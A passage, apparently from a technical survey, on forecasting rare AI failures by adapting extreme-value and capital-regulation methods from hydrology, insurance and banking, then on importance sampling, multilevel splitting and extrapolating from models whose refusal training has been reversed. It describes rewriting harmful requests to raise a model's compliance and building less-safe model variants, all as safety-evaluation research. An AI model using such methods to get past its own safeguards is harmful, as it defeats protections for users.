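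Labelling errors can easily distort the weight this much. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of the rare prompts but also flags 0.5% of ordinary ones. It will flag about 0.59% of all traffic, nearly six times the true share, and the forecast will be too high by about 3.5. The evaluator can correct for this if she knows both error rates precisely:

$$e=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}}.$$

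With these numbers, however, a false positive rate of 0.4% instead of 0.5% would double the estimated weight. For a rare class, having people check a sample of the flagged prompts may be better.

The weight and the scores must also describe the same class. If the evaluator scores only expert-written attacks but takes the weight from all attempted attacks, including clumsy ones, her forecast will probably be too high. She could instead treat expert-written and clumsy attacks as two classes, each with its own weight and fit.

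### Where rivers and AI systems differ

Hydrologists know the main causes of floods before they look at a particular river. They may need to divide a class further, as Yu and colleagues suggest for rain, but they don't expect a new source of water. AI evaluators have no comparable list of failure mechanisms, and the sum over classes gives zero weight to any mechanism they leave out. Separate fits therefore help with known but rare mechanisms, but evaluators need other methods for undiscovered ones.

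Attackers also differ from rivers in that they change their prompts once they learn what works. If a published attack raised the rare class's share from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the one-in-100-million score in the example would rise from 23.0 to 32.2. Hydrologists face a slower version of this problem, because warming is changing how much precipitation falls as snow and therefore how often each kind of flood occurs. With separate fits, an evaluator can update the weights from recent usage without scoring everything again. If attackers also find more effective prompts within the class, its score distribution changes too, and she has to collect and score new prompts.

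## Thresholds, safety margins and stress scenarios in finance and insurance

Insurers and banks hold money against losses larger than any in their records, so they have to extrapolate a tail, as AI evaluators do. When the data are too sparse to fit a tail, regulators still need a figure for how much money to require. They may then use a fixed multiplier, a formula based on the bank's size, or an assumed disaster.

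### Thresholds for insurance claims

Actuaries have used the Pareto distribution for large losses since 1925, according to Charpentier and Flachaire, and they now routinely use peaks over threshold. A standard example is a set of 2,156 Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990, each above one million kroner. In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, McNeil (1997) set the threshold at ten million kroner and fitted the 109 losses above it. He estimated a shape ξ of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.14, and a scale of about 7 million. Under this fit, one loss in 100,000 exceeds about 990 million kroner. With the scale held fixed, lowering ξ by one standard error reduces that figure to 410 million, and raising ξ by one standard error increases it to 2.6 billion.

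The choice of threshold adds to this uncertainty. Charpentier and Flachaire note that real losses may follow a power law only in the very high tail, perhaps above the 99.9% quantile. An AI evaluator with 10,000 scores would have ten above that level. Resnick has also illustrated how badly the Hill estimator can perform when a tail is only approximately a power law, using what statisticians call "Hill horror plots".

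A mixture makes the choice of threshold harder. Beirlant and colleagues remark that mixtures are common in the far tail of claim data, which suggests that insurers often face this problem. For the Belgian car claims, they fitted a power law with an extra term for the departure from it. The fit worked when it included claims down to about the 600th-largest, but failed when it included almost the whole sample. An evaluator who fits such a model to AI scores can use more of them, but most of the added scores may come from the common mechanism.

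### Joining one distribution to another

Some insurers avoid discarding the smaller losses by using a spliced model, which has one distribution for the body of the data and another for the tail. Let h and H be the density and distribution function of the body, g the generalized Pareto density of the excesses, u the join, and φ the share of losses above it. Then

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}(1-\varphi)\,\dfrac{h(x)}{H(u)}, & x\le u,\\[2mm] \varphi\,g(x-u), & x>u.\end{cases}$$

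The simplest way to choose the join is to fix φ, for example at the top 10%. Ergashev, Mittnik and Sekeris note that such a rule spares the modeler a choice but can put losses in the tail sample that don't belong there. Guégan, Hassani and Naud, in *An Efficient Threshold Choice for the Computation of Operational Risk Capital*, join a lognormal body to a generalized Pareto tail and choose u by a bootstrap. Other models estimate u together with the remaining parameters, so uncertainty about the join widens the forecast's range. Scarrott and MacDonald (2012) survey these models in *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification* and warn that a poorly fitting body can distort the tail.

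A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose that the modeler takes φ from the body, as 1 − H(u), and requires the density to have no jump at u. The scale of the tail must then be

$$\sigma=\frac{1-H(u)}{h(u)},$$

which is one divided by the body's hazard rate at the join. The body alone now determines σ, so thousands of ordinary scores can override the evidence of the highest ones. Leaving φ free and allowing a jump avoids this, although the density then looks less natural.

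It is also possible to replace the sharp join with a gradual one. Beirlant and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Frigessi and others in which a weight p(x) rises from 0 to 1 as losses grow:

$$f(x)=\frac{(1-p(x))\,h(x)+p(x)\,g(x)}{Z}.$$

The constant Z makes the density integrate to 1, and software usually has to calculate it numerically. A later model by Naveau and others (2016) fits rainfall of every intensity without a threshold, using a smooth transformation of the generalized Pareto distribution that leaves the upper tail's shape unchanged.

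Splicing addresses the choice of threshold, but it does not separate two mechanisms, because each can produce scores on both sides of the join. In the earlier mixture of exponentials with means 1 and 2.5, half of the scores above the crossover level of 7.7 still come from the common mechanism. The average excess over that level is therefore 1.75, instead of the rare mechanism's 2.5. With the join at the crossover, a fitted exponential tail gives a one-in-ten-million score of 23.7, when the true score is 28.8. The join has to lie well above the crossover, where few scores remain.

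In AI, a spliced model is most useful when the evaluator needs the whole distribution. For example, the aggregate risk of at least one bad output can depend on millions of ordinary prompts as well as on the few worst. Modeling the body of the distribution adds little if the evaluator wants only the worst score.

### Capital for a one-in-1,000-year loss

Operational risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems, and from outside events, such as rogue trading and fraud. Under Basel II, the international bank rules of 2004, a large bank could calculate its capital for this risk with its own model. *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk* (Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger, 2007) explains that regulators gave banks almost complete freedom of method in the hope of healthy competition between their modelers. But the capital had to cover the total annual loss that a bank would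 exceed in only one year out of 1,000.

When losses have a heavy tail, a disastrous year is usually the result of one enormous loss. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, give the approximation that follows from this. If a bank has λ losses a year on average, then in the terms used here

$$\text{capital}\approx Q(1{,}000\,\lambda).$$

A bank that has λ losses a year records about λT losses in T years, so it extrapolates by a factor of 1,000/T regardless of how many losses it records. With ten years of data, the factor is 100.

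Banks sort these losses into eight business lines and seven event types, much as hydrologists sort floods by cause, and both end up with too little data in some categories. Horbenko and colleagues used a public database with 5,462 losses from 2,431 financial institutions, mostly over 20 years. Only 26 of the losses came from damage to physical assets and 36 from business disruption and system failures. Banks therefore pool data, but outside data contain too many large losses because smaller ones are left out. One consortium records only losses above €20,000, and the public database starts at $1 million. A collection of AI incidents or successful attacks would have the same bias, so an evaluator should not use it to estimate how common such failures are.

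### When the average loss is infinite

Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004) analyzed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports that the estimated tail indices for the eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, two of them significantly so. A power law with an index of 1 or less has an infinite mean. Any sample still has a finite average, but that average does not settle as the sample grows, because a new loss can always outweigh all the earlier ones.

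No real loss can have an infinite mean, because the amount of money in the world is finite. Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models can still fit the data better over the range that matters, and that cutting off the tail at some maximum can mislead because the results depend on the cutoff. Pooling data across banks may partly explain why losses appear to have an infinite mean. Horbenko and colleagues cite evidence that individual banks' losses have a finite mean, while the pooled losses may not. Mixing banks with different tails can make the combined tail look heavier, as mixing failure mechanisms does.

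*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) discusses what such fits imply for diversification. A bank with two independent businesses normally needs less than twice the capital of a bank with one, because both businesses are unlikely to have a terrible year together. But if losses follow a Lévy distribution, which has a tail index of 0.5, the bank with two businesses needs four times the capital, because the sum of two independent Lévy losses has the same distribution as one loss multiplied by four.

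Most AI risk scores are not amounts of harm, so their averages need not be infinite. But an evaluator may want to measure failures in money, such as the amount an agent loses by mistake. Chen and Wang list estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of losses from cyber incidents. A tail index below 1 implies an infinite mean, so a forecast of the average cost per query would be meaningless. To check for this, the evaluator can track the largest cost as a share of the total. Charpentier and Flachaire note that this share shrinks to zero as the sample grows only if the mean is finite. She could then report the one-in-n cost, which exists for any tail. The mean excess plot would not help, because it estimates an average that is also infinite.

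### A dispute over the shape of the tail

Dutta and Perry studied a later set of bank losses and concluded that extreme value theory often failed on data with many large losses. They proposed the g-and-h distribution instead, which stretches a standard normal variable Z:

$$X=\frac{e^{gZ}-1}{g}\,e^{hZ^2/2}.$$

For positive h, the tail approaches a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = h, but Degen and colleagues show that the convergence is extremely slow. With g = 2 and h = 0.2, which are within the ranges that Dutta and Perry fitted to banks, the limiting ξ is 0.2. Around the one-in-1,000 loss, however, the tail behaves like a power law with ξ = 0.78, and even around the one-in-a-billion loss ξ is still 0.52. A power law matched to the curve at the one-in-1,000 loss puts the one-in-a-million loss at about 136,000, more than double the true 64,000.

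This distribution has a single formula and one mechanism, yet its estimated shape, ξ, would keep falling as the threshold rose through the range a bank could use. An evaluator who sees ξ drift in AI scores therefore can't conclude from the drift alone that the scores come from a mixture. Dutta and Perry also asked whether a model that fits well gives a realistic amount of capital. An evaluator can make a similar check by converting the forecast to failures per day and comparing it with the rates seen in earlier releases.

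### How a few losses determine the capital

Suppose a bank has 100 losses a year, measured in multiples of the smallest loss it records. Ordinary losses follow a power law with a tail index of 2, and a small share of all losses come from a second mechanism with an index of 0.8. The bank's capital is roughly equal to the loss size that only one in 100,000 losses exceeds.

| Share of losses from the second mechanism | Expected number in ten years | Capital | Compared with no second mechanism |
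|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 316 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 540 | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 10 | 5,600 | 18 times |
| 2% | 20 | 13,400 | 42 times |

At a share of 1%, the second mechanism produces nearly all the losses at the level that determines the capital. But the crossover level is the one-in-1,070 loss, so a ten-year record has only about one loss above it. Chernobai and Rachev's *Applying robust methods to operational risk modeling* found a similar concentration in real data, where the highest 5% of publicly reported losses accounted for up to 76% of the capital charge.

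A bank must decide whether such losses are relevant to it. A loss may come from a fraud that could never happen at that kind of bank, or it may be the first case of something that will happen again. Horbenko and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of the distribution the bank wants to fit and an unpredictable source of outliers. They point out that five irrelevant, extraordinarily large losses among 5,000 are enough to make the sample's 99.9% quantile meaningless, and that maximum likelihood estimation usually doesn't protect against such outliers.

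Their remedy is robust estimation, which limits how far any one loss can move the fit. They applied it to 500 losses from asset management. Maximum likelihood gave ξ = 1.28, while two robust estimators gave 1.43 and 1.52, which raised the capital by 28% and 48%. Limiting the influence of single losses made the forecast more cautious in this case. Nobody knows the true quantile, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimate was best.

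For AI, robust fitting suits errors such as a faulty grader giving a harmless answer the highest score, but not a visible second failure mechanism, because it would limit the influence of the scores that reveal the worst deployment failures. An evaluator should read the inputs behind isolated high scores before choosing whether to use it. She can also test her method on simulated contamination. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) does this by drawing an average of 5% of losses from a distribution with more extreme parameters. If the contamination changes the forecast tenfold, the forecast depends heavily on the assumption that the data are uncontaminated, which she probably can't check.

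### Why regulators withdrew banks' own models

Small errors in ξ cause large errors in capital. Suppose a bank extrapolates a power law from its one-in-10 loss to its one-in-100,000 loss, which is 10,000 times rarer. If ξ has a standard error of 0.1, an estimate one standard error too high multiplies the capital by $10{,}000^{0.1}=2.5$, and an estimate one standard error too low divides it by 2.5. These errors don't cancel, so the average capital over many samples is about 1.5 times too high even when the estimates of ξ are right on average. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) notes that a bank's required capital can also be unstable from year to year because the bank selects a different type of distribution.

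In a 2016 proposal, *Standardised Measurement Approach for Operational Risk*, the Basel Committee, which sets the international rules, said that the models were too complex. Banks' methods also varied so much that their capital figures were hard to compare and had lost credibility. The final standard, *Basel III: Finalising Post-Crisis Reforms* (2017), replaced the models with one formula. It starts with a business indicator, a measure of size based mainly on income. The basic charge B is 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. For banks above the first €1 billion, a multiplier then adjusts B for past losses:

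$$\text{capital}=B\times\log\left(\exp(1)-1+\left(\frac{L}{B}\right)^{0.8}\right),$$

where L is 15 times the average annual loss over ten years. National regulators may set the multiplier to 1, which removes past losses from the calculation.

A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a basic charge of €270 million. If it loses €18 million a year on average, L is also €270 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the capital requirement is €270 million. One more loss of €1 billion would raise the annual average to €118 million and the capital requirement to about €490 million. The logarithm dampens the effect of an extreme loss on capital, whereas the same loss could have changed a fitted tail far more.

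The counterpart in AI would be a requirement based on simple quantities, such as the number of daily queries and the tools a system can use. A developer might have to monitor a system continuously above a certain number of queries, regardless of its tail forecast. The requirement wouldn't depend on estimating a tail from a partly visible mixture of failure mechanisms, and a developer couldn't weaken it by choosing a favorable threshold. But two systems with the same number of queries and the same tools would face the same requirement even if one were much more dangerous.

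### Removing changes in volatility

Market losses come from a mixture that banks can partly observe, since prices move much more on some days than on others. Suppose that 90% of days are calm, with normally distributed losses of standard deviation 1, and 10% are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 3. Over all days, losses exceed 7.0 one day in 1,000. The threshold with the same probability is 3.1 on calm days and 9.3 on turbulent days. A bank that always uses 7.0 is far too cautious on calm days, and on turbulent days its losses will exceed 7.0 ten times as often as it expects.

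McNeil and Frey (2000), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, filter out the changes before fitting the tail. They first estimate each day's standard deviation $s_t$ from the day before:

$$s_t^2=a_0+a_1r_{t-1}^2+b\,s_{t-1}^2,$$

where $r_{t-1}$ is the previous day's unexpected price movement. They then divide each day's unexpected loss by its standard deviation and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest results. To forecast tomorrow's one-in-n loss, they multiply the one-in-n standardized loss by tomorrow's estimated standard deviation and add the expected loss.

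An AI evaluator could model how the average and spread of scores change with a continuous feature, such as conversation length, then standardize the scores and fit one tail distribution to all of them. Classifying conversations as short or long would instead leave her with two smaller samples. The method assumes that the standardized scores have the same tail at every length, so she should compare their tails across lengths. If users start having longer conversations, she can update the forecast. The method helps with a partly visible mixture when she can measure the feature behind it, but it can't account for a failure mechanism that no measured feature predicts.

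### Multipliers and exceptions

Banks traditionally calculated their one-in-100 market loss from a normal distribution and then multiplied it by three. Charpentier and Flachaire describe this multiplier as an allowance for model error and say regulators could raise it if experience showed it was too small.

Chebyshev's inequality gives some support for the number three. For any symmetric distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, it implies that the chance of a loss above x is at most s²/(2x²). This bound equals 1% at x = 7.1s, which is about three times the normal distribution's one-in-100 loss of 2.3s. At one in a million, the same argument requires a factor of about 150, because the bound gives 707s and the normal distribution gives 4.8s. The argument also requires the true standard deviation, so even the bound may be too low if a bank estimates s from a record in which a hidden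 mechanism has not appeared.

If an evaluator multiplies a forecast number of failures by a fixed safety factor, the factor may be large enough to cover ordinary fitting errors at one deployment size but far too small at another. It will cover failures from a hidden failure mechanism only by luck.

Regulators also check market models by counting exceptions, the days on which a loss exceeds the forecast. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (2019) compares 250 days of results with the loss forecast to be exceeded on one day in 100, so a correct model averages 2.5 exceptions. The capital multiplier is 1.5 for four or fewer exceptions and rises in steps to 2 for ten or more. It is lower than the old multiplier of three partly because it applies to a more cautious measure, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes in a period of stress. A trading desk with more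 than 12 exceptions in a year loses permission to use its model.

The count is a weak test for a single bank. A correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years, while a model with twice the correct exception rate has four or fewer in 44% of years. The count also tests only the one-in-100 loss and gives little information about the one-in-10,000 loss.

AI evaluators could do better because they have far more observations. If a system handles 250 million inputs, about 250 of them, give or take 16, should exceed its true one-in-a-million score. If 500 inputs exceeded the forecast score, these exceptions would clearly show that the forecast was wrong. But the evaluator would have to score every input. If she scored only a random one in 1,000, she would expect 0.25 exceptions on average. Banks must also compare each forecast with the result for the positions they held at the time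 of the forecast, leaving out fees and later trades. Similarly, an evaluator should count exceptions separately for each version of a model and its safeguards. Such a count can reveal a hidden failure mechanism, but only after deployment has begun.

### Stress scenarios for factors with too little data

The 2019 standard has a separate rule for risk factors, such as a particular interest rate or share price, that have too little data to model. A factor has enough data if the bank has at least 100 real prices for it from the past year, or at least 24 with no fewer than four in any 90-day period. If a factor fails this test, the bank must leave it out of its main model and hold capital against a stress scenario instead. The scenario must be at least as cautious as the main model, which is calibrated to a loss at the 97.5% level in a period of stress. If the regulator doesn't accept the bank's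 scenario, the bank must use the maximum possible loss.

For most of these factors, the bank combines the scenario losses $L_i$ with the formula

$$\sqrt{\left(0.6\sum_i L_i\right)^2+\left(1-0.6^2\right)\sum_i L_i^2}.$$

Ten factors with a scenario loss of 1 each then require capital of 6.5. Treating the losses as independent would give 3.2, and assuming they all happen together would give 10.

An evaluator could apply a similar data test to classes of input. Suppose she has scored only 20 prompts in some language, and one query in 10,000 will use it, or a million out of ten billion. She could leave the class out of the tail fit and assume it fails as often as the worst class she has tested well. If that rate is 1%, the scenario adds 10,000 failures. If she has no good reason to think the classes are comparable, it could add up to a million. This treats a mechanism as potentially serious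 until enough data show otherwise, whereas leaving the class out of the forecast altogether would treat it as harmless.

One objection to scenarios is that they present judgement as measurement. A bank with too few prices to fit a model also has too few to verify that its scenario is at the 97.5% level, and the formula above combines several such guesses into a precise total. A bank that wants to hold less capital also has a reason to choose a mild scenario, as does a developer who wants to release a model.

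A fitted tail depends on judgement too, only less visibly. Moscadelli disagreed with Dutta and Perry about which kind of distribution to use, though all three were experienced modelers. In the earlier example with ten scores, changing only the fit moved the forecast from no failures to 74,000. With a scenario, a reader can at least see the assumption and dispute it. This justifies using scenarios where data are scarce, but not attaching a probability to them. An evaluator should therefore report the scenario's failures separately from the tail forecast and say who chose the assumptions.

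Like separate fits for each mechanism, stress scenarios cover only the classes of input that the evaluator has already identified.

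## Bounding and finding failures that the evaluation set lacks

A mechanism that is missing from the evaluation set doesn't affect the fitted tail, but its absence limits how common it can be. As before, the chance that M random inputs all miss a mechanism with share e is about $\exp(-Me)$, which falls to 5% when Me is about 3. An evaluator who finds no input from the mechanism can therefore say with 95% confidence that its share is below about 3/M. With M = 10,000, the limit is 3 in 10,000, so up to 300,000 of a billion deployment inputs could still come from the mechanism.

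### Carrying the bound into a forecast

Let $S_0(x)$ be the fitted survival function and $S_1(x)$ the share of the unseen mechanism's inputs that score above x. Then, with the same confidence,

$$S(x)\le S_0(x)+\frac{3}{M}\,S_1(x).$$

The evaluation gives $S_0$ and 3/M, but it contains no scores from the unseen mechanism, so the evaluator has to assume $S_1$. The table uses the earlier evaluation of 10,000 prompts, in which the score rises by 2 points for each factor of ten in rarity and the fitted one-in-a-billion score is 19. It shows how much the result depends on the assumed $S_1$ when the unseen mechanism has the largest share the bound allows.

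| Assumed scores of the unseen inputs | Inputs above 19 in a billion | One-in-a-billion score |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed like the ordinary scores | 1 | 19.0 |
| 5 points higher | 1.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 points higher | 31 | 22.0 |
| Twice as high | 18 | 23.9 |
| All above 19 | 300,000 | No limit |

Without an assumption about the tail, the data bound only fairly common scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one input in n exceeds. All M sampled scores fall below Q(n) with probability $(1-1/n)^M$, which is about 5% when n = M/3. The highest of 10,000 scores is therefore a 95% upper bound on Q(3,300), but the sample doesn't limit the scores of much rarer inputs.

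The 3/M bound also applies to one mechanism at a time, not to all unseen mechanisms together. Suppose that 10% of inputs come from 100,000 different mechanisms, each affecting one input in a million. An evaluation set of 10,000 would miss 99% of these mechanisms, and the missing ones would account for 9.9% of deployment inputs. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula for the total probability of unseen categories, divides the number of categories that appear exactly once in the sample by M. Here about 990 mechanisms would appear once, which gives the correct 9.9%. Many mechanisms with a single example are therefore a warning that more are missing. To use the estimate, the evaluator must be able to sort inputs by mechanism.

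Finding no failures in a test is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to keep the chance of certifying a system with a 1% failure rate below 5%. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. The paper also calculates that it takes 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold from a failure rate of 1% towards one of 0.5%, but about 4.6 million to make the same shift from one in a million towards half that rate. These calculations treat the prompts as independent draws, so a clean result on a curated set bounds the failure rate only for prompts of that kind.

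### Asking the same prompts again

An evaluator can also miss failures by sampling too few answers to each prompt. Five harmless answers to a prompt rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure probability above 45%. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five answers to each of 5,694 prompts and then, in a separate run, 150 answers to each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

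They then trained a classifier on the first five answers to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of these prompts that it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. Choosing prompts that resembled known failures worked nearly as well for Qwen. Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors, because the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of answers and had many chances to flag a harmless one among 150. This method finds risky prompts but does not estimate their failure rates. It also depends on resemblance to first-round failures, so it is unlikely to help with a mechanism that caused none of them.

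### Sampling some categories more often

When an evaluator suspects that a category of inputs causes failures, she can sample it more often than users send it and correct for this by weighting the failures. Suppose one user prompt in 1,000 is in a certain language, and she draws half of her test prompts from that language. She then weights each failure in that language by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each other failure by 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The average weight per test prompt, counting non-failures as zero, estimates the failure rate across all inputs.

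Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, automated the choice of what to oversample. They used templates for school mathematics problems, with blanks for names and numbers that gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fill the blanks at random and run the model on a batch of problems.
2. Find the values that occur most often in the failures, after correcting for how often the procedure sampled them.
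3. Sample those values more often in the next batch, and repeat.
4. Draw a final batch and weight each failure by its original probability divided by its new one.

They also draw a fixed share of problems from the original distribution, which stops any single failure from dominating the estimate. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

The method works well when failures are concentrated, as they were here. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, run at low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. This reduction matters because uniform sampling takes about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

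The method can find an unexpected trigger, such as 2/7, without anyone having to guess it first, but only among the values in its templates. It will miss a trigger that depends on something the templates leave fixed, such as the language of the problem. It also provides no information until a batch contains a failure, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to estimate.

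### Searching for inputs with importance sampling

Sampling by category is a simple form of importance sampling, which draws inputs from any distribution that makes failures common and then reweights them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two importance sampling methods that don't use predefined categories. They estimated how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next token (a word or word fragment). The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. One method used the model's gradients to favor input tokens that made the target token more likely. The other took a random walk through inputs, moving towards those that came closer to producing the target token.

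Wu and Hilton compared these searches with a method that splits the model's internal activations into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs into many artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target. This method does not search for a failing input. They found importance sampling more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison and showed that, for the rarest targets, the searches often found no input that produced the target, so their estimate was zero. The original scoring hid this weakness because Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which turned the zeros into usable numbers. An evaluator can't make that adjustment because she doesn't know the true probabilities, and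 she could easily mistake a failed search for a safe model.

A search that finds some failures can also mislead the evaluator. Suppose that a second mechanism causes one failure in 100,000 inputs, but the search distribution produces such inputs only once in a million draws. In a test of 1,000 draws, she will miss the mechanism 99.9% of the time. If she does draw one of these failures, it gets a weight of 10, and she estimates the mechanism's failure rate at 1%, a thousand times too high. The estimates average out to the correct rate over many tests, even though each one is wrong. When she misses the mechanism, the usual standard error doesn't reflect the omission, because it is based only on the failures she has drawn.

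This approach estimates risk across inputs, and it can find a mechanism nobody has proposed if the search happens to reach it. So far the evidence comes from models with one to four layers and single-token outputs. The researchers could also calculate the weights because the input distributions had simple mathematical forms, which real user traffic does not have.

### Importance sampling for one prompt

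*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same idea to the answers to a single prompt, using the altered model described earlier. The researchers altered the model using the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe examples. To keep the weights manageable, they let the altered model write only the first part of some answers, or mixed its word choices with the original model's. They used a tenth of the prompts to choose the combination with the least expected noise.

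The estimates require that the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can. Mixing in some of the original model guarantees this in principle, but the sample may still contain no example of a rare form of harmful answer. The method also needs a reliable judge of harm. The comparison with brute-force sampling excluded prompts for which 10,000 answers contained no harm, so it is stronger evidence for the method at probabilities around one in 10,000 than at much smaller ones.

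A low estimated failure rate for one prompt is weak evidence that similar prompts rarely fail. The researchers had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewrite. The method can measure such differences once someone supplies the rewrites, but it does not search for new kinds of prompt.

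### Multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of common ones. For increasing score levels $L_1<\dots<L_m$, the probability of exceeding the last is

$$S(L_m)=S(L_1)\,\frac{S(L_2)}{S(L_1)}\cdots\frac{S(L_m)}{S(L_{m-1})}.$$

To use this method, an evaluator scores 1,000 random inputs and sets the first level so that the top 100 exceed it. She makes small random changes to copies of those 100, keeping a change only if the score stays above the level, until she again has 1,000 inputs. The top 100 of these set the next level. Each level keeps a tenth of the inputs, so about one random input in a million exceeds the sixth level, which takes about 5,500 evaluations to reach. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million inputs to find 100 that exceed it.

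The hard part is making small changes to text while preserving the probability of each input. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) solves this by defining its own distribution of prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a second language model, called the surrogate, to turn them into a 40-token prompt. A small change to the numbers gives a similar prompt. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

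The researchers looked for answers that ran to at least 20,000 tokens or repeated themselves almost completely. The method found these failures in all 40 combinations of model, surrogate and behavior, across ten open-weight models. Using 3,700 evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it estimated that one prompt in 3,000 led to an answer that long. In four combinations that the researchers also tested by ordinary sampling, the average estimates fell within the 95% intervals of the direct counts.

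These probabilities are calculated over a different distribution of inputs from the one users send. When Eshra and colleagues switched surrogates, the estimate for the same model and behavior changed by up to a factor of 100. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 55% with one surrogate and 0.9% with another. They present the results as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts and warn against reading them as deployment rates.

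Splitting can find a mechanism nobody has proposed, because it selects inputs by score alone, but it can also lose a rare mechanism at an early level. In the earlier mixture of exponentials with rates 1 and 0.5, the rarer mechanism affects one input in 1,000 but dominates above a score of 13.8. A starting sample of 1,000 has a 73% chance of containing no rare input among its top 100. If small changes cannot turn a common input into a rare one, all later levels will then contain only common inputs. The procedure will estimate the chance of a score above 18.4 at one in 100 million, when the true chance is 11 times that. Repeating the whole procedure from new random inputs helps, because runs that keep the rare mechanism will give much higher estimates.

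A failure that depends on an exact phrase is even harder to find, because prompts that almost contain the phrase may score no higher than any others. In that case, no series of levels leads towards the failure.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal activations, which avoids changing text. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, then move step by step towards activations that would make the model choose the target token. This method produced fewer estimates of zero than searching for inputs, and less bias than recombining activations. Its accuracy depends on the fitted distribution, and some of its worst underestimates arose because that distribution had the wrong tail. It also returns activations instead of prompts, so the evaluator gets an estimate of how likely a failure is but no example of an input that causes it.

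The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalized errors. One common measure penalizes an estimate ten times too low about five times as heavily as one ten times too high. The recombination method scored best on that measure because it tended to overestimate, while splitting usually scored best under a symmetric penalty. Before comparing methods, an evaluator should decide how much worse an underestimate would be than an overestimate.

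*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* applies related sampling methods to a model's answers. It reports using 8 million generations to study answers with properties that it estimates would occur once in a hundred trillion.

### Extrapolating along a path of models

A developer often has a less safe version of a model, in which failures that are rare in the original are common. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) created a series of models between Qwen 3 4B and a version without its tendency to refuse by averaging the two models' logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. They measured how often the intermediate models complied with a harmful request, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that rate wherever the rate was below 50%, and extended the line to the original model.

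Pernice and Aranguri tested the path method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. The test measures only how well the method ranks requests, so the estimated rates could all be wrong by the same factor without affecting the result. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

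Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the estimated rates themselves. They start from a base model M and a version N with extra safety training, and reverse the change that the training made:

$$\log p_\alpha(u)=\log p_M(u)+\alpha\left[\log p_M(u)-\log p_N(u)\right]-\log Z_\alpha,$$

where u is a possible next token and $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safer model, 0 gives the base model, and positive values give models less safe than either. The method then works as follows:

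1. Sample some answers at several values of α and measure how far they have moved from the base model's. This needs no judging and shows roughly where failures become common.
2. Choose one value α* just before the failure rate starts to level off, sample 1,024 answers there, and judge them.
3. Use the share of failures as the rate P*. Calculate how quickly the probability of each failed answer changes with α, and average these to get the slope s* of the log rate.
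4. Estimate the rate at any other α as $P^*\exp\left((\alpha-\alpha^*)\,s^*\right)$.

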